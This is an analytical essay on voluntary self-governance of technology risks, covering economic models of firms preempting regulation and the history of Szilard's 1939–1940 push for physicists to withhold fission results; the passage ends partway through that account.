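# When private actors agree to limit a technology's risks: the conditions and the evidence for them

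## What voluntary self-governance is

Voluntary self-governance is an arrangement in which private actors coordinate to limit the harm their work could do to third parties, with little involvement from governments or official standards bodies. The actors may be scientists, companies, journals or a mix of these. Private actors have made such arrangements in biology and AI when no law required them. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombined DNA until a conference could discuss the dangers. Makers of synthetic DNA later agreed to screen their orders and customers, and since 2023 the leading AI companies have made joint commitments on safety.

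The words "third parties" matter because much private rule-making mainly benefits the people who make the rules. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia earn more by limiting their own lobster catch, since more lobsters survive to breed. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members made 60 percent of the quality women's wear sold in the United States, refused to supply retailers it considered "unethical". Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes how the Guild audited shops and held trials until the Supreme Court stopped it. In both cases the people who drew up the rules expected to profit from them. When the danger is an epidemic or a bomb, most of the benefit of restraint goes to people outside the agreement.

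*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) calls a scheme voluntary if the state does not require firms to join, even if customers or campaigners press them hard to do so. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body that grew out of the American fire insurers' inspections, was voluntary in this sense. A manufacturer could decline its tests, though it would probably lose market share.

### Law, state-backed bodies and company policy

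Under voluntary self-governance, a company that refuses to join may lose customers or its good name, but it keeps its legal right to operate because the state's law-making power does not back the arrangement. Some bodies called "self-regulatory" are closer to ordinary law, under which the state writes the rule and punishes those who break it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a not-for-profit organisation that oversees American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. Every broker-dealer that sells to the public has to be a member. FINRA examines each member at least every four years and can suspend or ban it, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes arrangements of this type as a delegation of the state's own law-making power.

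A single company's policy also differs from self-governance. Ogus observes that legal writers use "self-regulation" for a collective constraint, although the word could literally cover any standard that a firm's managers set for themselves. A company that publishes its own safety rules doesn't bind its rivals, and it can rewrite the rules next year. Potoski and Prakash think joint rules are more credible partly because they are harder to change than one firm's policy. Individual policies can still become self-governance, for instance when several companies adopt similar ones on the understanding that the others will keep to theirs.

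Few real cases fit neatly into one of these categories. Ogus arranges them along two scales. The first is autonomy from government, which ranges from rules private to a group to rules that need a minister's approval. The second is legal force, which ranges from formally binding rules, through rules with no penalty except ostracism, to rules anyone may ignore. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl) sorts similar arrangements into three types: self-regulation without political intervention, "regulated self-regulation" within a framework set by legislation, and "co-regulation", in which officials and private actors write the rules together. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese 2020) defines a further type, "meta-regulation", as a deliberate effort to induce firms to create their own internal regulations.

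Cases also move along these scales over time. Governments wrote the standards of Underwriters Laboratories into law decades after they were introduced. The biologists of the 1970s eventually asked the federal government to regulate their work. Maurer considers that a rather limited kind of self-governance, but he is interested in their decision to hold back certain experiments until the government could act. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) extends the idea of governance much further, to research culture and the way scientists learn their profession, which surely shape what scientists do but are not agreements.

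A workable test of voluntary self-governance is whether private actors took the first step and could have declined to take it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created and ran Performance Track, which offered publicity and modest regulatory relief to companies the agency considered environmental leaders, so the programme fails this test. Research on such programmes still helps explain why firms join and what they do afterwards.

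### Why joint restraint is hard

Suppose that twenty laboratories can all do a prestigious kind of experiment that carries a small chance of releasing a dangerous organism. A laboratory that stops gives up papers, grants and perhaps a lead of several years, and it bears that loss alone. The chance of an accident falls slightly, which benefits everyone, including the laboratories that gave up nothing. Each director can therefore reason that stopping would add little to their own safety whether or not the others stop, so their laboratory does better to carry on. If all twenty directors reason like this, nobody stops, even though each of them might have preferred that everyone did.

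This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes two ways it does damage. Some actors may hold back while others take advantage of them, or the effort may never begin, in which case there is a free-rider problem but no free rider. An older version of the entry adds that someone cheated in a two-person exchange can walk away, but a group that has restrained itself for its own good cannot punish outsiders by giving up its restraint without harming itself.

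The problem has this form only if every member would be better off with everyone restrained. Technology risks do not always meet that condition. If the harm would fall entirely on strangers, or on people not yet born, members gain nothing for themselves by restraining their work, even if everyone joins the agreement and keeps to it. For members to benefit, the harm must matter to them in some way. They might be in danger themselves, or care about the people who are. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a paper on dual-use products (those usable for both beneficial and harmful ends), considers two commercial routes: firms may face legal liability if their products lead to a disaster, and a disaster may lead to excessive regulation of the industry.

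Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives two conditions, either of which can enable a group to act on a common interest. The first is small numbers. Each member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. The second is "selective incentives", which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. Many proposals to support self-governance rely on one of these conditions.

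### The five conditions

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) compares historical efforts and lists five conditions that organise most of the evidence: a salient risk, a credible threat of government action, a small field, support from gatekeepers and endorsement by credentialed scientists.

A risk is salient when it seems vivid and plausible to the people who would have to act on it. Signs of salience include a recent accident, a war or an alarming experiment, and evidence that people in the field were talking about it before the effort began. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, followed the deadly accident at Bhopal in India in 1984. The proposed mechanism is that the sacrifices restraint requires are certain and immediate while the harm is speculative, and a striking event makes the harm harder to dismiss. But once an agreement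 exists, historians can easily mistake some earlier event for its trigger.

Political scientists call the threat of government action the "shadow of hierarchy". It shows up in bills, hearings, official reports and remarks by participants that somebody else will write the rules if they don't. Doing nothing then becomes risky, because the likely alternative to a voluntary rule is a compulsory and perhaps clumsier one. Firms may also hope for preemption, meaning that their voluntary action keeps a stricter law from passing. The threat's force depends on what firms expect. Héritier and Lehmkuhl treat such threats as a matter of probability, and Maurer notes that promoters of private standards often exaggerated them. Firms can still free-ride under the threat, because a law that never passes also spares the firms that did nothing.

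One can judge whether a field is small by counting the groups able to do the risky thing and measuring how much of the work or the market the largest few control. Members of a small field can know, reach and watch one another, and each has a larger share in the result. Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Whether a field counts as small depends heavily on where one draws its boundary. Loke remarks that the AI community is large if defined broadly, but that far fewer groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

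Gatekeepers can deny others something they need, such as publication, funding, insurance or sales. When they make access depend on restraint, they supply one of Olson's selective incentives, because anyone who carries on loses that access. A supportive editorial alone imposes no such loss. The medieval University of Paris, for example, used its buying power to drive uncooperative publishers out of business. In industry the gatekeeper is often an anchor firm, a large and publicly visible customer that can impose standards on its suppliers. In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Maurer argues that such customers need not be unanimous, because once enough of them demand a standard, a supplier loses money by serving only those that don't.

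The last element is endorsement by credentialed scientists, meaning researchers whose standing gives their opinion weight with colleagues and officials. An observer would check who signed, how the field regarded them at the time rather than later, and whether others joined before or after they did. Most people in a field cannot assess an unfamiliar hazard for themselves, so they rely on someone they respect. Colleagues are also less likely to attribute a proposal to ignorance or rivalry when a respected scientist has endorsed it.

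These conditions are not independent. An accident can make a risk salient and prompt talk of legislation in the same week, and a journal editor may be both a gatekeeper and an eminent scientist. If two conditions are present in every successful effort, we cannot tell which of them mattered by counting successes.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People ask whether self-governance "works", and the question runs together at least four things.

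| Outcome | What an observer would need to see |
|---|---|
| An effort starts | A proposal, meeting or code, and comparable fields in which none appeared |
| Actors join it | The members, set against everyone who could have joined |
| They comply | Audits, inspections or other records of what members did |
| The risk falls | Harm or exposure, compared with what would have happened without the effort |

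These outcomes have different causes, which can even conflict. Potoski and Prakash treat founding a programme, recruiting members and preventing shirking as separate problems, and they note that strict rules tend to attract fewer participants. A code with almost no requirements might therefore enrol an entire industry. Full membership would then be nearly worthless as evidence about safety, even though it would show that recruitment had succeeded.

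Joining does not show that a member complies, because a member can benefit from the reputation without doing the work. Responsible Care began without effective outside inspection or any way to punish members that ignored its standards. Even if members comply, the risk may not fall, because the dangerous work may continue among non-members or in another country, or the rules may cover the wrong danger. The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA left biological warfare off the agenda, as Sundaram notes, so even full compliance could not have solved that problem. A risk can also fall for unrelated reasons, for example because new research shows that the original fear was exaggerated.

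Loke's five conditions are primarily claims about whether efforts start. Some of them may also help with later stages, but that needs separate evidence for each condition and stage. A large customer that checks its suppliers, for instance, could improve compliance as well as recruitment. A frightening accident may get everyone to join the talks but have no influence on what they do five years later.

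### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists use models to work out what a self-interested actor would do, given assumptions about each actor's costs and benefits. These models can show that a proposed mechanism is coherent and under which assumptions it fails. Other methods are needed to determine whether a particular industry fits those assumptions.

Historical cases show the order of events and, where letters or minutes survive, the reasons people gave at the time. If an editor asked a scientist to withhold a paper and the scientist did so the next day, that is fairly direct evidence that the request mattered. But a single case cannot show what would have happened if the editor had not asked.

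Comparing cases partly fills that gap by showing whether a condition was present where efforts succeeded and absent where they failed. But the cases are few and differ in many respects at once. They are also skewed towards famous agreements, because historians study those and proposals abandoned in informal conversation leave no record.

Statistical studies can draw on hundreds or thousands of firms, usually in programmes to reduce pollution. They are better suited to examining who joins, who complies and what effects a programme has than why it was created. They also need data on firms that stayed out. The EPA credited Performance Track with reducing pollution, but Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash object in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that the agency never collected trends for non-members, and so had no basis for saying what the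 programme had caused. Even with those data, firms that join may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured. There are no accident figures for a catastrophe that has never happened, so researchers have to use proxies such as the number of orders screened.

Experiments deal with self-selection by assigning people to conditions at random. A researcher can vary the size of a group, or add a threat of punishment, and attribute the difference in behaviour to that change. But a volunteer who gives up a few dollars in a laboratory game is in a very different position from a company that gives up a year's lead over its competitors.

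## Economic models of self-restraint by firms

In a hypothetical industry, a proposed law would cost each firm 10, and it will pass with probability p unless the firms adopt a joint safety code. The code costs each firm 3 and makes legislators drop the bill. Without the code, each firm expects to lose 10 × p, so adopting it reduces every firm's expected loss whenever p is greater than 0.3.

A single company that owned the whole industry would have nothing more to consider. Separate firms must each consider whether legislators would revive the bill if that firm didn't sign. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that legislators will drop the bill only if all ten firms sign. A firm that expects the other nine to sign will sign too, because signing costs 3 and refusing has an expected cost of 5. Now suppose that seven signatures are enough and seven firms have already signed. An eighth firm will refuse,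 because refusing costs it nothing. Seven firms pay for the code and three benefit for free, so every firm would like to be one of the three. It is also possible that nobody signs, since a firm that signs alone pays 3 and still faces the law.

Legislators might instead become more likely to pass the law with each firm that refuses to sign. If each refusal in an industry of n firms raises the probability of the law by p/n, refusing costs a firm an expected 10p/n, and it signs only if p is greater than 0.3n. With two firms, p must exceed 0.6, and with three it must exceed 0.9. With four firms, p would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible, so no firm signs, even if the law is certain to pass when all refuse and the code would save each firm 7.

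The threat of legislation determines how much the firms can save together, and the number of firms affects how much of that saving depends on any one of them. Whether a code can be sustained also depends on how legislators respond when some firms don't join. Ten firms can sustain a code if legislators hold off only when every firm joins, but four cannot if the response grows gradually with the number of firms that stay out.

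### Preempting a law

The illustration assumes a value for p and a price for the code. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) instead uses a three-stage game to derive the strictness of the law and the amount of voluntary action from the interests of the people involved.

In the first stage, a few identical firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They cannot reverse the decision, perhaps because they have built it into their equipment. In the second stage, consumers, who buy the product and also suffer from the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them and agree on a strategy. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the law will require firms to cut. In the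 third stage, the firms produce and sell, each choosing its output by taking the others' output into account.

When the firms decide how much to cut voluntarily, they take into account that consumers may campaign for more. Consumers could win a larger total cut this way, but they would have to pay for organising and lobbying, while the voluntary cut costs them nothing. They will therefore accept somewhat less than they could win, so the firms can avoid a campaign by offering a smaller cut.

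In this version of the model, firms preempt a campaign only when consumers' cost of organising is intermediate. If organising is very expensive, consumers will not campaign even against firms that have done nothing, so the firms do nothing. At lower costs, the firms have to offer a voluntary cut to prevent a campaign, and the cut has to grow as organising gets cheaper. It may eventually cost the firms more than a campaign would, at which point they abandon preemption and voluntary action drops abruptly to zero.

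The lower limit doesn't always exist, however. Lobbying is expensive too, and if consumers would have to spend enough on it, firms may find it worth preempting them even when organising is free. Maxwell and colleagues found it easy to construct numerical examples of either pattern.

Firms are more likely to preempt a law when they can coordinate. If all of them promise a large cut, each would rather skip its share and let the campaign for the law go ahead, because the others' cuts have already reduced what the law will demand. Large promises therefore fail unless the firms can hold one another to them. Smaller cuts can survive even when firms act separately, because each firm knows that skipping its share would set off the campaign, which would cost it more than making the cut. Since coordination lets firms preempt a law in more situations, Maxwell and colleagues saw a reason for antitrust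 law to tolerate such agreements.

The model does not predict that preemption becomes rarer as the number of firms grows. More firms make free-riding worse, but they also change how strict a law the political contest would produce, and that change can go either way. Maxwell and colleagues cite work by Arora and Cason, who found voluntary pollution cuts more often in unconcentrated industries, which counts against the idea that having fewer firms helps.

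Coordination is useful in this model because cutting pollution brings a firm no private benefit. Schinkel and Treuren instead studied an industry whose customers will pay more for responsibly made goods. They found that firms that agree directly on their level of effort make less effort than firms that compete. The effect of a joint code on standards may therefore depend on whether customers were already rewarding the more careful firms.

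Maxwell and colleagues show that when firms preempt regulation by voluntarily cutting pollution, both they and consumers are better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had lobbied for regulation. The firms must gain, or they would not have chosen to make the cut. They cut just enough to make consumers indifferent between lobbying and staying out. But consumers who lobby after a voluntary cut do better than those who lobby without one, because they end up with less pollution and spend less on lobbying. Accepting the cut must therefore also be better for consumers than lobbying without one. The proof requires that each side's lobbying have little influence on how effective the other side's is.

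In this model, voluntary cuts can leave consumers better off but less safe than the law would have. When organising to lobby is almost too expensive for consumers to attempt, the voluntary cut is close to zero and well below what the law would have required, but consumers gain because they save the cost of a campaign. When organising is cheap, firms may cut more than the law would have made them. Even the law falls short of the ideal, because the many consumers free-ride on one another's lobbying more than the few firms do. Helping consumers to organise can backfire, because if a campaign becomes too easy, firms may stop trying to preempt the law, and both sides then pay for a lobbying fight.

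The model assumes that the people at risk can organise if they are willing to pay for it. Foreigners and people not yet born cannot lobby at any price, so firms in the model have no reason to restrain themselves for these groups' sake.

### Threats that may come to nothing

Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms know exactly what a campaign costs and how it would end. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) relaxed both assumptions in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*. They found only partial support for the prevailing view among economists and officials that a stronger threat brings more voluntary action.

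In their model the law would require a cut of 0.5, and a cut of size z costs the industry z². Campaigners must spend an amount k to get a bill proposed, and the bill passes with probability p. If the firms have already made a voluntary cut V, a successful bill adds only 0.5 − V. The campaign is therefore worth its cost only if p × (0.5 − V) is greater than k, and firms can prevent it by cutting at least 0.5 − k/p. If they do nothing and the campaign goes ahead, their expected cost is p × 0.25. With k set at 0.05, the formulas give these figures:

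| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut that prevents a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since no campaign would pay |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Cuts voluntarily |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Takes its chances with the bill |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Cuts voluntarily |

Firms gain from preempting a weak threat of legislation because a small gesture is enough, and from preempting a strong one because the law is otherwise almost certain. When the threat is moderate, they do better to wait, because campaigners demand nearly as much as the law would and the firms have a good chance of escaping the law. This middle gap in preemption closes if campaigning is expensive enough (here, if k is above about 0.074). The earlier illustration has a single threshold because the code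 there costs 3 whatever the value of p.

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue that slowly gains political support might produce an early burst of voluntary action, then a lull, then a second burst. If so, an observer who looked only at the lull could wrongly conclude that threats don't matter.

Uncertainty about the campaigners' costs can also lead firms to cut either more or less. With a 90 percent chance of passage and a known cost of 0.17, the firms cut about 0.32. If the cost might equally well be 0.12, 0.17 or 0.22, they raise the cut to 0.37 to deter even the cheapest campaign. But if the known cost is 0.05, they cut 0.45, and they lower the cut to 0.39 when the cost might equally well be 0, 0.05 or 0.10. A group that can campaign for nothing will accept only the full amount the law would require, so the firms cut just enough to deter the most expensive campaign.

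A firm and a regulator can both prefer a negotiated agreement to the chance of a law. In the first illustration, with p at 0.5, a firm that expects to lose 5 will accept any agreement that costs it less than 5, and a regulator who expects to get the law only half the time will accept something weaker than the law. Segerson and Miceli analysed such agreements in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) and a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In the companion paper, a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that benefits both. A more probable law generally raises the amount of abatement they agree on. If the law is probable enough, they may, but need not, reach the socially best level. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

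A bargain always exists here, while Lyon and Maxwell's industry gives up on the middle range. I think this is mostly because the models differ in who can make a promise.

When legislation has a 50 percent chance of passing in their model, both sides would gain if the industry cut 0.3 and the campaigners stopped campaigning. The industry would pay 0.09 instead of an expected 0.125, and the campaigners would get 0.3 instead of an expected 0.2 after costs. But once the firms have made the cut, the campaigners do better by continuing, because a 50 percent chance of another 0.2 is worth twice what the campaign costs. The firms foresee this and offer nothing. In Segerson and Miceli's model, by contrast, the regulator gives up the legislation as part of the deal.

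Economists disagree about whether such agreements are good for society. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* assumes that rival lobbies determine how likely legislation is, and finds that an agreement always emerges and is more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, compared several ways governments might make policy and could not rule out agreements that raise costs and reduce welfare. The conclusion seems to depend on how each model represents politics, and it is hard to check whether that representation fits a real legislature.

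### How many firms take part

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) distinguished groups by whether any one member would gain enough from the common good to provide it alone. If one would, the group can get at least some of the good without any organisation. Such a member is more likely to exist in a small group or in a group with one very large member, who then tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden.

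Dawson and Segerson (2003) worked out which firms join a voluntary agreement when a regulator threatens a whole industry. Their working paper, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, appeared in a journal in 2008. In their model, the regulator sets a target for total emissions and promises to tax every firm if the industry misses it. Their simplest example has two firms. Each emits 10 units and earns 100 if left alone, and a firm that cuts its emissions by x units loses x². The regulator wants total emissions of 16. A tax of 4 per unit would meet this target, because each firm would cut 2 units, and each would earn 64 after paying the tax.

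If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one joins, it can meet the target alone by cutting 4 units, which leaves it with 84 and the other firm with 100. If neither joins, each earns 64. A firm therefore does better by staying out when the other joins (100 rather than 96) and by joining when the other stays out (84 rather than 64). As a result, exactly one firm joins, and the industry meets the target.

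The same logic holds for larger industries. With ten such firms and a target of 80 units, the participants have to cut 20 units in total. Four participants would cut 5 units each and earn 75, which is better than the 64 they would earn under the tax. Three would have to cut almost 7 units each and would earn about 56, so they would prefer the tax. If five joined, one could leave and the other four would still keep the agreement. Four is therefore the only stable number of participants at which the industry meets the target. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, only the smallest group whose members earn more by participating than under the tax is stable.

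They also show that an industry may do nothing at all, and that this outcome is stable if no firm gains by meeting the target alone. With the numbers above, a firm acting alone would gain in an industry of two, break even in an industry of three, and lose in an industry of four or more. Here the number of firms matters much as Olson described. The agreement is still possible in a larger industry, but each participant has to expect enough others to join.

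Free-riding in this model makes protection more expensive without reducing the total amount, because a few firms make deep cuts that would have cost less if all firms had shared them. In the two-firm example, the firms together earn 184 under the agreement, compared with 192 before tax if the regulator imposes the tax. They still prefer the agreement because they don't pay the tax under it.

Much of this result depends on the threat being a tax, which takes money from firms in addition to the cost of cutting emissions. Participants are therefore willing to do more than their share to avoid it. If the regulator instead threatened a rule that only made each firm do its efficient share, an agreement would need every firm to join and would save them nothing. The model also assumes that the regulator is certain to carry out the threat.

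The models also assume that participants can make up for an absent firm by cutting more themselves, which fits pollution better than many dangerous technologies. If one of ten laboratories takes too little care with a pathogen, the other nine cannot prevent an accident there by taking more. An agreement that leaves out most firms could therefore meet an emissions target but be nearly useless against this kind of risk.

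Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, also found unequal effort in a model of two firms that compete for investors and would prefer to disclose little about themselves. The threat of regulation makes the firms disclose more, usually just enough to prevent it. But in many cases they can prevent it only if one discloses more than the other, and they may fail to settle which one will. Suijs and Wielhouwer cite hedge funds as a real case in which firms failed to prevent regulation. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the American securities regulator, warned the funds that rules were coming and that the only question was who would write them. The funds did not disclose enough, and governments in the United States and Europe wrote the rules.

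There is some evidence that firms reason as the participation models assume. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare whether firms join to sustain a generally useful institution or to get benefits that only members receive. The data fit the first explanation better.

### Shared reputation after an accident

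None of the models so far includes salience directly. Their firms already know the relevant costs and probabilities, so a vivid event can only change those values, not make the firms take a danger more seriously. A disaster might make a law more likely, for instance, or make campaigning cheaper by teaching the public about a hazard. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a lower cost of campaigning can start voluntary action where there was none, but if the cost falls too far, voluntary action can end.

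King, Lenox and Barnett proposed another route to self-restraint in a 2002 book chapter on what they called the "reputation commons problem". Outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones. As *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* summarises the argument, it may be physically impossible to trace pollution to a particular offender, or regulators may find it cheaper to regulate a whole industry than to establish blame. One firm's accident then damages the reputation of the whole industry, which no firm can protect alone. *Banks' Reputation Commons* argues more generally that when outsiders judge an industry collectively, all its members face sanctions if one of them seriously violates expectations.

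When one firm's accident can harm its rivals, firms have a selfish reason to care about each other's safety, even if no legislator is paying attention. A major accident strengthens this reason by showing them how much they can lose through another firm's mistake. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one American chemical firm's accident did to others increased after a major crisis and decreased after the industry formed a self-regulatory body.

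A shared reputation gives firms a clearer reason to want a joint programme than to pay for one. Non-members also benefit when the industry's reputation improves, so the free-rider problem returns. The argument also depends on outsiders being unable to tell firms apart. If customers could identify the safest firm, that firm would do better to advertise its own record than to improve everybody else's. Finally, a firm that wants to protect its industry's reputation has a reason to reassure the public, but this may not require making anything safer.

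### Large customers and their suppliers

Customers can sometimes overcome free-riding by refusing to buy. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, by Sebastian von Engelhardt and Stephen Maurer, models suppliers of a dual-use product, such as artificial DNA, and the companies that buy it for research, such as drug makers. The buyers first choose a safety standard for the suppliers, and the two markets then determine prices and quantities. The paper is marked as work in progress. It omits the proofs of two of its seven propositions and supports some of the others with verbal arguments or graphs.

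A stricter standard makes each order more expensive to fill, because suppliers have to take precautions such as screening customers. It also makes a disaster less likely, which reduces the damages suppliers expect to pay. Competition passes both effects on to buyers through the price. If courts would make suppliers pay the full cost of any disaster and nobody fears a political reaction, the price is lowest at the standard that is best for society, and buyers who care only about price will choose it. If courts would make suppliers pay only part of the cost, the price does not reflect the whole danger and buyers choose a standard that is too weak. Liability for a catastrophe would almost certainly be incomplete, because a supplier would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone.

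Von Engelhardt and Maurer argue that fear of a backlash raises the standard that buyers want but widens the gap between that standard and the socially best one. In their model, a drug maker that expects a disaster to shut down its whole field has a good reason to demand care, whatever the courts might do. But a shutdown would also deprive patients of useful medicines, and the drug maker counts only its own lost profits. The socially best standard therefore rises more than the drug maker's does. Buyers with more market power come closer to the socially best standard because they capture more of the value that a shutdown would destroy.

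The paper's results do not show that the gap must widen when buyers fear a backlash and liability is also incomplete. The paper proves that buyers who fear a backlash ask for too low a standard when liability is complete. It also states, without proof, that buyers ask for too low a standard when liability is incomplete and there is no backlash. The argument does establish that fear of a backlash does not guarantee an adequate standard.

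Buyers may also disagree about the standard. Those with more profit at stake tend to want a stricter one, and in the model a large buyer could impose it on everyone by requiring its suppliers to apply it to all their sales, including sales to other companies. A supplier that switched to the weak standard to win the business of a small buyer who prefers it would lose the large buyer's orders. It would spend less on precautions but face a higher expected bill for damages. If the small buyer's orders are too few to cover that bill, no supplier will switch, and the small buyer has to accept the strict product.

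Buyers therefore do not need to be unanimous, which supports Maurer's claim elsewhere about anchor firms. But von Engelhardt and Maurer demonstrate the result with one graphical example and leave the general conditions to future work. The large buyer must be able to find out what suppliers do for their other customers and to replace a supplier that defects, and the buyers who prefer the weak standard must be too few to keep a supplier in business. Real markets do not always meet these conditions. Von Engelhardt and Maurer note that rival standards in forestry and food safety had reached a stalemate in which retailers accepted several of them, so presumably only the lowest had any force.

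Buyers who don't know enough to choose a standard themselves have to pick from what suppliers propose. In von Engelhardt and Maurer's model, established suppliers can have a reason to propose a weak standard, because it keeps newcomers out. A strict standard reduces expected damages, so a company can survive with fewer sales, which leaves room for a newcomer. This account follows the paper's fifth proposition and its graph, but the abstract describes established suppliers proposing a high standard, and the formal proof is missing. Von Engelhardt and Maurer advise buyers to choose a stricter standard if newcomers offer to meet it, because the offer suggests that it is probably affordable. They believe that the rivalry between two screening standards for artificial DNA followed this pattern.

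In this account, buyers learn what is feasible by watching companies compete. None of these models includes a credentialed scientist who might tell buyers instead, so the models provide no evidence on whether such endorsements help.

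## Nuclear fission in 1939–1940 and recombinant DNA in the 1970s

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs for more than five years before anyone knew of a process that could power one. In 1933 he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that reacts releases particles that set off others. Two years later he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists share results in this area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), and found that leading British physicists thought a chain reaction was unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting money from a patent he had taken out, and considered secrecy alien to science.

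Szilard's skeptics were right about the physics. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that people took Szilard for a crank, "perhaps accurately", because his patent relied on a nuclear process that nobody had observed.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In January 1939 Szilard, who was in New York without a job, heard that scientists in Europe had discovered fission, in which a uranium atom struck by a neutron splits in two. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about this and started with Enrico Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize and moved to Columbia University.

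According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the danger and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

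On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that American physicists might decide to stop publishing on the subject and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to the same laboratory about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

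The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, a day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and agreed to ask for a delay. When news of the French paper arrived, he argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released by each fission. He thought that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because they would see his results without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

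While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a detailed plan to a friend in the French group. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was likely or that secrecy would hold, but he still drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined too, so only the French had not agreed.

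The French first replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late, because they had read a press report that the Washington group had already announced similar results. Szilard answered that the Washington paper concerned a different and harmless effect. The French cabled that they would publish. On 7 April they sent an estimate of the number of neutrons to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April.

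Pegram, too, decided in favour of publication. Weart attributes this mainly to the French refusal, but Szilard recalled a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results, and he concluded that they had leaked. Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

The April paper persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

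### The review scheme of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to help with secrecy and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications. The committee did almost nothing. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral proposed that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

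Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay one of his own papers, which argued that a reactor would probably work. By his own account, he meant to tell the government that he would publish unless it asked him not to and took some action on the research. He also persuaded one of Fermi's graduate students to hold back a thesis.

That spring Fermi finished measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether a reactor could use carbon. The result was encouraging, and Szilard suggested keeping it private. Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled. But the next time Szilard called, Fermi told him that Pegram wanted the value withheld, and Fermi complied. Loke writes that Fermi decided to suppress the result, whereas Szilard and Weart attribute the decision to Pegram, though neither explains what changed Pegram's mind.

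Asking scientists one at a time soon proved unreliable. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley scientists reporting the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not noticed its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

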